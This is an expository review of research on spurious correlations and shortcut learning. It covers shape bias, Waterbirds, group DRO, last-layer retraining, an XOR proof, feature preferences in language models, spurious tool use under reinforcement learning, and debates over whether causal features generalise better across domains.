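In *Would you still call this Dax?*, Tür, Kamath and colleagues (2026) showed people and five vision-language models a picture of an object with a made-up name, then an altered version, and asked them to rate from 1 to 7 whether the name still applied. For both people and models, ratings fell most when parts were added or removed or the shape was distorted, and much less when the colour changed. But the models extended names too readily. By the tenth step of removing parts or distorting the shape, people's average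 rating was below 3, while most models stayed between 4 and 6. Some of this was a general tendency to agree. When shown pairs of entirely different objects, one of the models gave a rating of 6 in 30% of cases.

These models had only one example, whereas Malhotra's networks trained on thousands of images in which another feature predicted the category. A model can therefore favour shape when it is shown a new object, but stop relying on shape when another feature predicts the category in training.

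### Is shape a cause?

An animal's biology produces both its shape and the texture of its fur, so both are effects of its species (anti-causal features), and texture is no more spurious than shape. With tools and furniture, shape has a better claim to be a cause, because a chair's shape lets someone sit on it and its paint makes no difference. Shape also tends to stay the same when the light, colour or material changes, so it is a sensible default for everyday objects even where it isn't a cause.

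People might favour shape because they believe it reflects what an object really is. Tür and colleagues describe one such theory, psychological essentialism, which holds that people think of categories as having a hidden causal identity that surface changes cannot alter. In their experiment, people were more willing to keep a name for a heavily altered object when it was familiar, such as a chair, than when it was new. By the last step, the difference was two points on the seven-point scale. The theory would explain this, but the researchers noticed that their image generator had more trouble altering familiar objects, so the new objects may have changed more.

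The experiments with invented objects are better evidence of a habit, because people kept using shape even when another feature predicted the category better. But they are a weak test of causal reasoning, because the participants had no information about how the categories arose. Someone who learned that a factory shaped the objects at random and coloured them by function might well ignore shape.

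The habit seems to be partly learned. *Exemplar Retrieval Without Overhypothesis Induction* (2026) describes an experiment in which 17-month-old children spent eight weeks learning names for categories defined by shape. They then began to extend the names of other new objects by shape.

Infants' limited eyesight may also contribute to the preference for shape. Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, trained ResNet-50 on pictures that began blurred, faint and nearly colourless and gradually became clear, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. The version that favoured shape most had a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% for a network trained only on sharp pictures. Those scores come from the disputed cue-conflict images, but a network trained this way also recognised 36% of abstract shapes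 hidden in scenes, compared with 9% for the standard network. Presenting the same degraded pictures in random order produced a weaker shape bias. If infants acquire the preference in a similar way, they don't need to understand causes to do so, and the preference could still work well for most of the objects they meet.

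## Two cues that go together: which one a network learns

When two features predicted the category equally well, the networks in the invented-object experiments usually leaned on one of them. Researchers often study that choice with Waterbirds, a set of pictures in which the type of bird usually goes with the background. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, built it by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto scenes of water or forest. The task is to tell waterbirds, such as gulls and mallards, from landbirds. In the training pictures, 95% of the birds of each type are on the matching background:

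| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

A rule that used only the background would get 95% of these pictures right but would misclassify every bird in the two small groups. Neither the background nor the bird's appearance causes the bird's type. Appearance is an anti-causal feature, meaning that the type causes it, and Sagawa and colleagues chose the backgrounds according to the type. The background is spurious because they removed that link in the test pictures, where each type of bird appears equally often on land and on water.

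They judged models by worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever of the four groups the model handles worst. A ResNet-50 trained in the ordinary way averaged 97.3%, with the groups weighted by their share of the training pictures, but its worst-group accuracy was 60.0%. The failure is hard to see in the average because small groups have little weight. Waterbirds on land make up 1.2% of the training pictures, so getting 40% of them wrong lowers the average by less than half a percentage point.

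Ordinary training minimises Σ p_g L_g, where p_g is a group's share of the training pictures and L_g is the model's average error on that group. Sagawa and colleagues instead minimised the largest L_g, a method called group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation). At first this raised worst-group accuracy only to 76.9%, because the network had memorised every training picture, leaving no error to reduce in any group. Stopping after one pass through the pictures, before the network could memorise them, raised it to 86.0%.

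Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, report 91.4% for group DRO and 92.9% for their own method. They got 74.9% from ordinary training, so the size of the problem depends partly on the training settings.

Sagawa and colleagues' results also suggest that the network learns the background first. After one pass of ordinary training, its average accuracy was 93.8% and its worst-group accuracy was 6.7%, close to the 95% and 0% of a rule that uses only the background. It got the exceptions right after many more passes, partly by memorising them.

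### Simple features first

In 2020 Shah and colleagues described "extreme simplicity bias", in which networks relied entirely on a simple feature and ignored a more complex one that was just as predictive. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the test with pictures split into two halves, like dominoes. The top half shows a handwritten 0 or 1, which is very easy to classify, and the bottom half shows something harder, such as a car or a truck. When the halves always agreed in training, the network used only the digit, and its worst-group accuracy on pictures with mismatched halves was 0%. When the halves disagreed in just 1% of the training pictures, networks learned the harder half as well.

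Calling a feature simple just because networks choose it would be circular. Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021), in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, looked for an independent measure of simplicity. They trained three very different kinds of network on small drawings in which colour, shape, size and orientation all predicted the category perfectly, then tested them on drawings in which these features conflicted. All three kinds classified the drawings by colour almost every time. Two of them matched the categories indicated by the other features only a third of the time, as expected with three categories if they used colour alone. The third, a small ResNet, also used size, shape and orientation somewhat, in that order.

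On photographs of faces, the networks used ethnicity most, then gender, then age. Those three features together could not account for the networks' perfect accuracy on faces where all the features agreed, so the networks must also have used some cue that nobody had labelled.

Scimeca and colleagues explain the preference for colour by considering the possible settings of a network's weights, which determine its behaviour. Each setting is a point in a space with one dimension per weight, and many points classify the training drawings perfectly. The points that do so by colour fill a far larger volume than those that use a less favoured feature, and they tend to lie in flatter regions, where small changes to the weights barely raise the error. Training starts at a random point and moves towards lower error, so it is more likely to reach a point that uses colour.

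Earlier theoretical work suggests that the region is larger because far more settings of a network's weights produce simple rules than complex ones. Complexity here means Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a rule. No procedure can calculate it in general, so Scimeca and colleagues used estimates, which matched the networks' preferences well. Their account explains where training is likely to end better than how it gets there.

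Experiments that follow training step by step show more directly which cue a network learns first. Li and colleagues used handwritten digits whose colour was correlated with the label, and found that the network learned the colour almost at once and the digit only later. Adding random noise to the pictures made the network depend on colour even more.

### A proof for exclusive-or

LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, proved that a small network learns a simple spurious feature before a harder true rule. Each example in their task is a list of d numbers, each of which is +1 or −1. The label is

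y = −x₁x₂,

so it is +1 if the first two numbers differ and −1 if they are the same. This is the exclusive-or rule. Neither number is any use alone, because whatever x₁ is, both labels are equally likely. The third number, x₃, is the spurious feature. It equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in a share λ of them. In Waterbirds, the corresponding share is 5%. The other d − 3 numbers are random noise.

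The network has two layers and computes

f(x) = (1/p) Σ aⱼ · max(0, wⱼ·x).

Each of the network's p neurons takes a weighted sum of the inputs and passes it on only if it is positive. The network predicts +1 if its output f(x) is positive and −1 if it is negative. All the weights start small and random, and each training step uses a fresh batch of examples.

LaBonte and Muthukumar compare this with the same task without x₃, where such a network is known to learn exclusive-or after a certain number of training steps. When x₃ is present and exceptions are very rare (λ must shrink faster than 1/log d as d grows), after about the same number of steps accuracy approaches 100% on examples where x₃ matches the label and 0% on the exceptions.

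Training first strengthens the weights on features that correlate with the label on their own. The average of x₃·y is 1 − 2λ, or 0.9 if λ is 0.05, while the averages of x₁·y and x₂·y are both zero. Some neurons start with a weight on x₃ that pushes the answer the wrong way, but training reverses these weights very quickly, and from then on every neuron pushes the answer towards x₃.

The weight on x₃ now grows exponentially. In each step its size increases by roughly

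η(|w₃| + θ),

where η is the learning rate, which sets the size of the steps, and θ is the size of the weights at the start. The weights that detect exclusive-or, which LaBonte and Muthukumar call the signal, also grow in proportion to their own size. But the fixed part of their growth, the counterpart of θ, is smaller by a factor of about √d. With 10,000 inputs, that is a factor of 100.

The signal has this disadvantage because a neuron can help compute exclusive-or only by switching on for some examples and off for others. Suppose two examples begin (+1, −1) and (−1, +1), and both have the label +1. If a neuron is on for both, their effects on its first two weights cancel out. The examples have a net effect on those weights only if x₁ and x₂ determine whether the neuron switches on, which requires the rest of the weighted sum to be close to zero. This seldom happens when the sum includes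 thousands of noisy inputs.

Next, the spurious feature begins to suppress the signal, for two reasons. One is that the common examples stop teaching the network much once it gets them right. The influence of an example on the weights is proportional to

1/(1 + eᵐ),

where m = y·f(x) is the margin, which is positive when the answer is right and larger when the network is more confident. At the start m is near 0, so this factor is 0.5. By the time x₃ has brought the margin to 3, the factor is below 0.05. The exceptions still have a strong influence, but there are too few of them to matter.

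The other reason is that a large weight on x₃ keeps each neuron's weighted sum away from zero, so x₁ and x₂ even less often determine whether the neuron switches on. Together, these effects slow the signal's growth exponentially as the weight on x₃ increases.

The outcome can differ if exceptions are more common, for example if λ is 0.1. When the margin reaches log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, the common examples push the weight on x₃ up with a force of 0.9 × 0.1, and the exceptions push it down with 0.1 × 0.9. These forces are equal, so the weight stops growing. Both kinds of example still favour the exclusive-or rule, so the signal for that rule can catch up.

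LaBonte and Muthukumar calculate how long that takes for a simplified model with a single neuron. If the signal starts at 0.01 and the learning rate is 0.05, their formula gives about 250 steps when λ is 0.1, 1,200 when λ is 0.01 and 8,100 when λ is 0.001.

Those numbers are probably optimistic for a whole network, since the signal remained suppressed in one of their simulations with λ at 0.1. With weaker correlations, the signal overtook the spurious feature in several neurons after about 500 steps. The network then consisted of two separate groups of neurons, one for exclusive-or and one for x₃, and it never completely lost the x₃ group. LaBonte and Muthukumar present this part as preliminary evidence, and they have a full proof only for very strong correlations.

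LaBonte and Muthukumar's proof rests on different assumptions from a result by Li and colleagues that may seem to conflict with it. Li and colleagues conclude that training on small random batches favours the intended feature, while training on all the data at once favours the shortcut. They assume that the network already contains separate parts for the two features, so their result concerns a later stage of training. LaBonte and Muthukumar assume batches so large that the randomness nearly averages out.

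### Retraining the last layer

A network that classifies birds by the background may still have learned a lot about birds. Kirichenko and colleagues trained networks on versions of Waterbirds that differed in what share of the birds appeared on matching backgrounds, then tested them on the usual pictures and on birds against plain grey. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

| Training pictures | Usual test pictures | Birds on grey |
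|---|---|---|
| 50% matching backgrounds | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| 95% matching | 73.8% | 93.7% |
| 100% matching | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Birds on grey | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When the background was removed, all the networks recognised the birds about equally well, including one trained without any pictures of birds on the wrong background. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's score for a picture was close to the sum of separate scores for the bird and the background. The network therefore had usable information about the bird, but the background could outweigh it.

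They corrected this by retraining only the last layer, which turns the features computed by the earlier layers into an answer. They trained the network in the ordinary way, discarded its last layer, and fitted a new one to a small set of pictures with equal numbers from each group. The rest of the network stayed as it was. The same method helped on three other datasets:

| Task | Correlated feature | Worst group: before → after | Average: before → after |
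|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird or landbird | Background | 74.9% → 92.9% | 98.1% → 94.2% |
| Blond hair or not (CelebA) | Gender | 46.9% → 88.3% | 95.3% → 91.3% |
| Whether one sentence follows from or contradicts another | Words such as "never" | 65.9% → 74.7% | 82.8% → 82.1% |
| Toxic comment or not | Mention of a social group | 55.6% → 70.1% | 92.1% → 87.2% |

Average accuracy fell in every case because the correlated feature was useful on data like the training data, as in the worked example with two features.

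This is good evidence that networks can learn the intended feature and then underuse it, but the finding is less general than Waterbirds makes it look. The networks were pretrained on ImageNet photographs, so they had probably learned a good deal about birds before training on Waterbirds.

The domino pictures are a stricter test because those networks were trained from scratch. When the two halves agreed in 95% or 99% of the training pictures, a new last layer could recover the harder feature, in the bottom half, almost as well as a network trained on that half alone. When the halves always agreed, it could still do this if the bottom half showed pairs of digits or clothes, but it did much worse with cars and trucks.

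The exclusive-or results fit this pattern fairly well. Where the correlation is imperfect and the neurons divide into two groups, a new last layer can give more weight to the neurons that carry the signal, which is how LaBonte and Muthukumar think the method works. Where exceptions are extremely rare, the signal hardly grows, so there may be little to recover. The theory does not show how often this happens in real networks, since it covers a two-layer network that starts from random weights, while most practical systems start from a network that has already learned many features.

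Other results suggest that the problem extends beyond the last layer. When Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of an ImageNet network on pictures with altered textures, its shape bias in the cue-conflict test rose from 21% to 34%, compared with 81% for a network trained entirely on such pictures. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, tried the method on medical data and concluded that it can help the worst group but leaves networks susceptible to spurious correlations.

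The makeup of the groups can change too. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) reports tests with a different mix of species in the small Waterbirds groups. Most of the existing methods it compares lost a notable amount of worst-group accuracy, and one that had done very well on the original pictures fell by about 35%. On coloured digits, last-layer retraining did much worse after a similar change.

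Most of these methods also need someone to specify in advance which groups matter. Gourabathina, Jeong and colleagues (2026) prove in *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* that there is at least one group whose omission from the list has one of two consequences. Either ordinary training already does as well as group DRO on the listed groups, or group DRO can produce a model that does worse on the omitted group than an ordinarily trained model.

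Their own method needs no group labels. It finds the examples where a trained network gives the correct answer a low probability, then learns a small correction along the directions in which those examples vary most. On records of intensive-care patients, this raised worst-group accuracy by 6.1 percentage points over ordinary training. On records of patients with heart attacks and related conditions, the gain was only 0.9 points, but ordinary training already reached 93.3%, and some rival methods scored substantially lower than that.

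### Spanish code and English prose

The same question arises when language models learn to sort text. In an informal study posted on a research forum in 2026, researchers fine-tuned (further trained) a small language model, Qwen3-1.7B, to separate Spanish code from English prose. When they then gave it Spanish prose and English code, the model sorted these by language, and whether a text was code made little difference.

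The researchers repeated this with 37 features, including formal style, medical topics, false statements and text in capitals. A different language model wrote most of the passages. The features formed 663 workable pairs, and they trained on each pair in both arrangements, for example Spanish code against English prose and then English code against Spanish prose.

They summarised the results by giving each feature a strength, much like a chess player's rating. If two features have strengths s_A and s_B, then on passages where they conflict,

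log-odds in favour of A ≈ s_A − s_B.

Suppose language has a strength of 9 and code a strength of 3. The difference is 6, so the model should favour the answer that language indicates, with odds of e⁶, or about 400 to 1. When the researchers left out one pair at a time and predicted which cue would win from the other pairs, they were right 92.4% of the time.

Features that run through a whole passage, such as its language or a spelling that replaces letters with digits, were among the strongest. Lying, harmful advice and flattering agreement with a user's mistakes were among the weakest. One model learned to separate emotional passages containing falsehoods from unemotional, accurate ones. When tested on an unemotional passage in which every sentence was false, the model grouped it with the accurate ones at odds of about 270 to 1, so a lie detector trained on such data would detect emotional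 language instead of lies.

The researchers also trained probes to do the sorting, and for these there is a neat explanation of strength. Suppose that Spanish shifts the model's average internal activity by a vector **a** and English shifts it by −**a**, while code shifts it by **b** and prose by −**b**. Spanish code is then at **a** + **b** and English prose at −**a** − **b**, so a simple probe scores passages along the direction **a** + **b**. The score for Spanish prose is

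(**a** + **b**) · (**a** − **b**) = |**a**|² − |**b**|².

If this is positive, the probe groups Spanish prose with Spanish code. The probe therefore learns whichever feature shifts the activity more, even though both features predicted the training labels perfectly. This explanation predicted well which feature the probes learned, but was less accurate for fine-tuned models.

The rule that a network learns the stronger cue also has exceptions. A model fine-tuned to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones learned mood, but a model fine-tuned to separate confident, sad passages from hedged, happy ones learned confidence. When two features were nearly equal in strength, about 40% of the fine-tuning runs produced a model that gave the same answer to almost everything.

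Adding an instruction that named the intended feature moved most fine-tuned models towards that feature, but it barely affected the probes. Another remedy was to add examples of one of the two missing combinations, such as English code, labelled by the intended feature. The model then handled the other missing combination correctly in 69% of cases, but this remedy usually failed when the difference in strength was greater than about 12.7. Most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying.

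This evidence is less secure than the published work on images. AI tools carried out most of the experiments, and the researcher who wrote them up did not check the code in detail. The researcher thought at least one conclusion was probably wrong, but that the overall story was about 80% likely to be correct. The ranking for probes was almost the same in four other language models, so it is unlikely to be a quirk of one small model.

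### Choosing a tool for the wrong reason

A language model can also use a spurious cue to decide what to do before it answers. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied a model that could search the web or run Python code. They trained it by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries out responses and training strengthens those that earn a reward, in this case for a correct final answer.

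The training set had 500 factual questions, for which searching is useful, and 500 maths problems, for which Python is useful. In each run, the researchers attached a cue to all the factual questions and none of the maths problems. One cue was a tag that looked like a reference to a web index, another was the word "reference" in brackets, and a third was an instruction to put the final answer between two markers. None of them affects whether a question needs a search. The researchers then tested the model on maths problems with and without the cue. The table shows how often it searched the web.

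| Cue | Advanced maths: without → with cue | School maths: without → with cue |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 2.7% → 22.6% | 0.9% → 40.1% |
| Answer markers | 1.7% → 23.4% | 0.0% → 9.5% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% → 9.5% | 1.2% → 21.3% |

Before this training, the model searched on fewer than 1% of these problems, with or without a cue. Someone who checked only the final answers could easily miss the change. On school maths, the web-index tag made the model search in 40% of cases, but its accuracy was similar with the tag (83.0%) and without it (84.4%), because it could ignore the search results.

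The reverse experiment produced almost no shortcut. Yang and colleagues attached cues related to code, such as the header of a Python notebook, to the maths problems. On factual questions, these cues made little difference to how often the model ran Python. The researchers attribute this to the model having learned to search effectively but not to use Python any better, so the cues had no newly learned behaviour to trigger. During training, accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on the advanced maths problems stayed between 45% and 50%.

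That explanation is plausible, but it rests on only two tools, one that the model learned to use well and one that it did not, and they also differ in other ways. A more accurate explanation might be that searching earned rewards during training and running Python earned few extra ones. Each result also comes from a single training run.

The meaning of the cue also mattered. When Yang and colleagues attached the code-related cues to the factual questions, the cues accompanied searching as reliably as the web-index tag had, but they increased searches on maths problems by at most 3.5 percentage points. The model presumably already had some association between web indexes and searching, which training strengthened.

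The shortcut also weakened when the correlation was less than perfect. With the answer markers, searches on advanced maths increased by 21.7 points when every marked training question was factual, 12.1 points when 90% were and 11.7 points when 80% were. At 70%, the increase disappeared. Each level was run only once, so the sharp drop between 80% and 70% could easily fall elsewhere for another cue or a longer training run.

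As a remedy, Yang and colleagues had a second language model judge whether each use of a tool was necessary. The reward was one point for a correct answer, minus half a point for each unnecessary use. This reduced the effect of all three cues to 0.3 percentage points or less, without an overall loss of accuracy. However, the remedy depends on a judge that can already identify which questions need a search. This is easy for maths problems but may be much harder for the mixed tasks people give to such systems.

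## Sixteen prediction tasks: causal features against all features

In Waterbirds, a model that uses the background does worse because the researchers broke the link between background and bird type in the test pictures. Census surveys and hospital records contain no such deliberate break, so a non-causal feature may keep the same relation to the outcome from one state or hospital to the next. In 2024, a large study of data like these found no advantage in restricting models to causal features. Researchers still disagree about whether this result shows a weakness in causal methods or in the tests.

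### The case for using only causes

Suppose a set of features X₁, …, X_k includes every direct cause of the outcome Y, so that

Y = f(X₁, …, X_k) + e,

where the noise e has mean zero and is independent of the causes. An intervention can set any variable other than Y to any value, but the function f and the noise stay the same. Under these assumptions, f has the best worst-case error of any rule:

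worst error of f over all interventions ≤ worst error of g over all interventions, for every rule g.

The rule g can use any features, including effects of Y. The earlier example with a causal feature X and an anti-causal feature S shows why g cannot do better. If an intervention sets X to x and S to t, then Y = x + e, and the rule aX + bS has a mean squared error of

((1 − a)x − bt)² + 1.

Unless a = 1 and b = 0, some choice of x and t makes this error as large as one likes. The rule that uses X alone always has an error of 1.

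The theorem does not guarantee that f will have the smallest error in any particular new domain. If the change is mild, a rule that also uses S can do better. In the earlier example, including S reduced the error until its link to the outcome had weakened by about 60%.

Using the theorem requires knowing which features are causes. Invariant causal prediction, which Jonas Peters and colleagues proposed in 2016, looks for them by comparing training domains. It tests whether each subset of the features has the same relation to the outcome in all the domains, then keeps only the features common to every subset that passes.

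For example, suppose S is Y plus noise in one training domain and half of Y plus noise in another, while X has a variance of 1 in the first domain and 4 in the second. The best rule for predicting Y from X alone is Y = X in both domains. The best rule from S alone changes from Y = 0.67S to Y = 1.11S, and the best rule from both features changes too. The empty subset also fails because the variance of Y rises from 2 to 5, so the method correctly selects only X, the cause.

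The method finds a cause only if the domains differ in a way that makes every subset without that cause fail the test. If X had the same variance in both domains, so would Y, and the empty subset would pass along with the subset containing only X. These subsets share no features, so the method would return nothing. Testing every subset also quickly becomes impractical, since 23 features have more than 8 million subsets.

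Invariant risk minimisation, the method of Arjovsky and colleagues, avoids this search. A model first computes a representation φ from the features, then applies a final rule w to it. Training minimises

Σ (error of w applied to φ in domain d), summed over the training domains,

on the condition that w is the best final rule for φ in every domain. Suppose φ is (X + S)/2 and w multiplies it by a number. With the variance of X at 1, the best multiplier is 1 when S is Y plus noise, and 1.14 when S is half of Y plus noise, so this φ breaks the condition. If φ is X, the best multiplier is 1 in both domains. A related method, risk extrapolation (REx), adds a penalty when the model's error varies between domains.

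### The study

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) compared causal features with all available features on 16 tasks. Each task has a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether someone voted or whether a patient died in hospital. The number of features ranges from 7, for predicting high lead levels in children's blood, to 7,491, for two tasks about intensive care.

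The test domain in each task differs from the training domains in a way that could easily arise in practice. The income task trains models on eight regions of the United States and tests them on New England. The unemployment task trains them on people with at least a high school diploma and tests them on people without one.

Nastl and Hardt sorted the features using published research and, for intensive care, the advice of a doctor. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly influences the outcome and the reverse is hard to argue. The "arguably causal" set adds features that plausibly influence the outcome, even if the outcome may also influence them. They were as strict about anti-causal features as about causal ones. In the diabetes task, which trains models on white respondents to a health survey and tests them on everyone else, the 25 features divide as follows:

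| Group | Number | Features |
|---|---|---|
| Causal | 4 | Education, having smoked at least 100 cigarettes, sex, marital status |
| Added in the arguably causal set | 13 | Body mass index, income, current smoking, diet, alcohol, exercise, mental health and others |
| Anti-causal | 6 | High blood pressure, high cholesterol, time since a cholesterol check, stroke, heart disease, health insurance |
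| Other | 2 | State, survey year |

The strict list leaves out body mass index because insulin treatment can make people gain weight. But obesity is one of the main causes of diabetes, so the four "causal" features are far from the complete set of causes that the theorem requires. The arguably causal set comes closer and is the fairer test of the theory.

The study covered decision-tree ensembles, neural networks, robustness methods such as group DRO, and five methods based on causal theory. For each method and set of features, Nastl and Hardt tried 50 settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on new data from the training domains. The main comparison required training about 42,000 models.

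### All features did best

On all 16 tasks, up to the margin of error, models that used all the features had the highest accuracy in and out of domain, and models that used the arguably causal features were more accurate than those that used only the strictly causal ones. Using only causal features didn't make accuracy more stable either. On seven tasks, accuracy fell significantly less between domains for models with all the features than for models with only the causal ones. Accuracy fell less with the causal features on just one task, hospital mortality, where the model simply predicted the more common outcome.

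The size of the advantage varied widely between tasks. On diabetes, out-of-domain accuracy was roughly 82% to 84% with every set of features, and always predicting the more common answer did as well. On unemployment, the range was roughly 95% to 96%. The choice of features mattered much more on income, where out-of-domain accuracy ranged from roughly 60% to 80%.

Five tasks had anti-causal features. Models that used only these features did no better in domain than always predicting the more common answer, and on two tasks they did extremely badly out of domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved out-of-domain accuracy on all five tasks, which Nastl and Hardt found astounding.

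This result is less surprising given how accuracy works for an uncommon outcome. Suppose 12% of people have diabetes, and high blood pressure triples the odds. The risk for someone with high blood pressure is then 29%, so the best guess is still "no diabetes", and the feature adds nothing to accuracy. If obesity independently triples the odds again, the risk for someone with both is 55%, and the best guess changes. The two features together therefore improve accuracy, even though neither does alone. This makes accuracy a fairly insensitive measure for these tasks, and on seven of them the models with causal features did little more than predict the more common answer. Nastl and Hardt reached the same conclusions using balanced accuracy, which gives both outcomes equal weight.

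They also tried using algorithms to find the causes. Invariant causal prediction was practical on six tasks but selected features as causes on only one, unemployment. The features were whether the person had worked in the past week, which is clearly an effect of unemployment, and the person's relationship to the head of the household. On four of the other tasks, it found no subset of features with the same relation to the outcome in every training domain. This suggests that the theorem's assumptions fail for those features, but with over 100,000 records, a test can reject a subset because of differences too small to matter.

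The PC algorithm, an older method that tests which variables become independent once others are held fixed, identified causes in four of 14 tasks. It classified high blood pressure as a cause of diabetes, whereas Nastl and Hardt treat diabetes as a cause of high blood pressure. None of the algorithms selected a set of features that outperformed the arguably causal set.

The five causal training methods, which include invariant risk minimisation and REx, need several training domains, so Nastl and Hardt could test them on only eight tasks. None of the methods outperformed standard models trained on the arguably causal features on any of these tasks. Their accuracy usually fell between that of models trained on the causal features and that of models trained on the arguably causal features. The methods may have learned a representation similar to those feature sets, or they may just have predicted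 poorly.

Mistakes in sorting the features are unlikely to explain the result. Nastl and Hardt removed causal features one at a time and also tried 500 random subsets of the features on each of 14 tasks. Some subsets beat the full set on one task, predicting whether a student will answer a question correctly in an online learning tool. Those subsets all lacked the feature that records which skill the question tests, even though the skill is almost certainly a cause of whether the student answers correctly. The distribution of skills differed greatly between the training schools and the test schools, so the model may have had too few examples of some skills to learn their effects.

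### Did the causes stay stable?

Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, argue that Nastl and Hardt's study did not meet the conditions of the theory it was testing. They examined the study's plots of concept shift for the three tasks with the largest gaps between causal and all features. A feature's concept shift is the change in its relation to the outcome between domains. In the income task, race and place of birth shifted a lot, although both were labeled causal. Age and difficulties with vision or thinking also shifted a lot in a task about public health insurance. Many non-causal features hardly shifted. Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the causal labels are wrong or hidden confounders distort the relationships.

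The second half of this reply is convincing. It explains how a model can gain from non-causal features in a new domain, and it fits the results when Nastl and Hardt removed such features one at a time. Income predictions got significantly worse without marital status or insurance through an employer. Neither seems to cause income directly, but both reflect a person's economic position in New England, as they do elsewhere.

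The first half is weaker, because a cause can shift in these plots even if its label is correct. Suppose Y = X₁ + X₂ in every domain, and each cause has variance 1. If the correlation between the causes is 0.5 in one domain and 0 in another, the slope of Y on X₁ alone falls from 1.5 to 1, although the mechanism is the same. The theorem applies to all the causes taken together, while the plots show each feature separately. The mechanism itself can also differ between places. Nastl and Hardt mention that smaller classes seem to have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but much less in California.

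Machlanski and colleagues also ran a simulation to show when causal features win. The outcome was

y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. As in the earlier example with X and S, the rule with all the features did better when s stayed at 1, and the rule with the causal feature alone did better when s changed to −1.

However, the formula computes y from r, so r would usually be read as a cause of y whose effect has reversed. The simulation therefore shows that relying on unstable features is dangerous, whether or not they are causes.

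Machlanski and colleagues suggest that Nastl and Hardt should have checked whether the features were stable before choosing them. That would have been a different experiment, because it would have selected stable non-causal features along with stable causes. Someone deploying a model also can't check its features in a domain where no outcomes are available yet.

### Stand-ins for hidden confounders

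Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues give a more specific explanation in *When Shift Happens* (2025, later presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026). They attribute the advantage of extra features to hidden confounders that vary between domains. In the task of predicting who receives food stamps, for example, a state's economic policies may affect both household income and the chance of receiving food stamps, but the data do not record those policies. Other features can stand in for them.

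A small example shows how this works. Let U be a hidden confounder and P a feature that U influences:

X = U + w

P = U + v

Y = X + U + e

In training, U and the three noise terms w, v and e are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. X causes Y, but P does not. In the new domain, the mean of U rises from 0 to m and nothing else changes.

| Rule | Error in a new domain | m = 0 | m = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
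| The true effect of X, Y = X | 2 + m² | 2 | 11 |
| Best trained rule from X, 1.5X | 1.5 + m²/4 | 1.5 | 3.75 |
| Best trained rule from X and P, (4X + P)/3 | 1.33 + m²/9 | 1.33 | 2.33 |

The rule with the correct causal effect predicts worst because it ignores U. The rule trained on X alone overstates X's causal effect but predicts better, because X also carries information about U. Adding P improves predictions further, both in training and in the new domain. The theorem does not apply here because one of the causes of Y is missing from the data. If U's influence on P changed between domains, adding P could make predictions worse.

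Reddy and colleagues trained five kinds of model on datasets and feature groups that Nastl and Hardt had also used. The table shows average out-of-domain accuracy.

| Training method | Causal features | Arguably causal | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boosted decision trees | 69.9% | 76.7% | 77.0% |
| Neural network | 69.7% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
| Group DRO | 69.6% | 73.5% | 72.3% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 61.2% | 63.0% | 64.9% |
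| REx | 56.6% | 63.5% | 63.1% |

For the boosted trees, the most accurate method, the arguably causal features account for almost all of the gain, and the remaining features add 0.3 percentage points. Three of the five methods did slightly better without the remaining features. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings for each method instead of tuning it, which may partly explain the low scores of the two causal methods.

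The evidence that hidden confounders caused the result is weaker. Reddy and colleagues asked GPT-4o to suggest confounders, but it can only offer plausible candidates. They also estimated how much information the domain adds about the outcome beyond the features, and report values between 1.88 and 2.13 for seven of eight datasets. Those estimates cannot be right, because a yes-or-no outcome contains at most 1 bit of information.

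Their theory has a gap as well. They argue that when a hidden confounder influences both X and Y, the information that a prediction Ŷ carries about the outcome equals

I(φ(X); Y | E) − I(φ(X); Y | Ŷ),

where φ(X) is the model's representation of the features and E is the domain. The first term is the information that the representation gives about the outcome within each domain, and the second is the part of its information that the prediction leaves unused. From this they conclude that models should learn relationships specific to each domain, as well as the ones that all domains share.

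When X causes Y, the formula does not hold in general. The 2025 version of the derivation assumes that the domain never gives more information about Y when X is known than when it is not. This assumption fails if X = U + w and Y = X − U. Y then equals w, so the domain alone gives no information about Y, but someone who knows X can use the domain to estimate U and so learn about Y.

The idea of stand-ins does not depend on that formula, and Nastl and Hardt's results give it some independent support. Predictions of public health insurance got significantly worse without the state and the survey year, probably because these features carry information about economic conditions.

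### Accuracy on the line

The third reply is that many benchmarks cannot show the benefit of avoiding spurious correlations. When researchers plot many models by their in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line, a pattern called accuracy on the line. Researchers commonly take this as a sign that harmful spurious correlations are rare in practice. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue instead that many benchmarks contain no shift that would make relying on a spurious correlation harmful.

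According to an earlier workshop paper, *On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, a test is useful only if the non-causal correlation reverses out of domain or becomes much weaker relative to the noise. Benchmarks with such a reversal do not show a strong positive relation between in-domain and out-of-domain accuracy.

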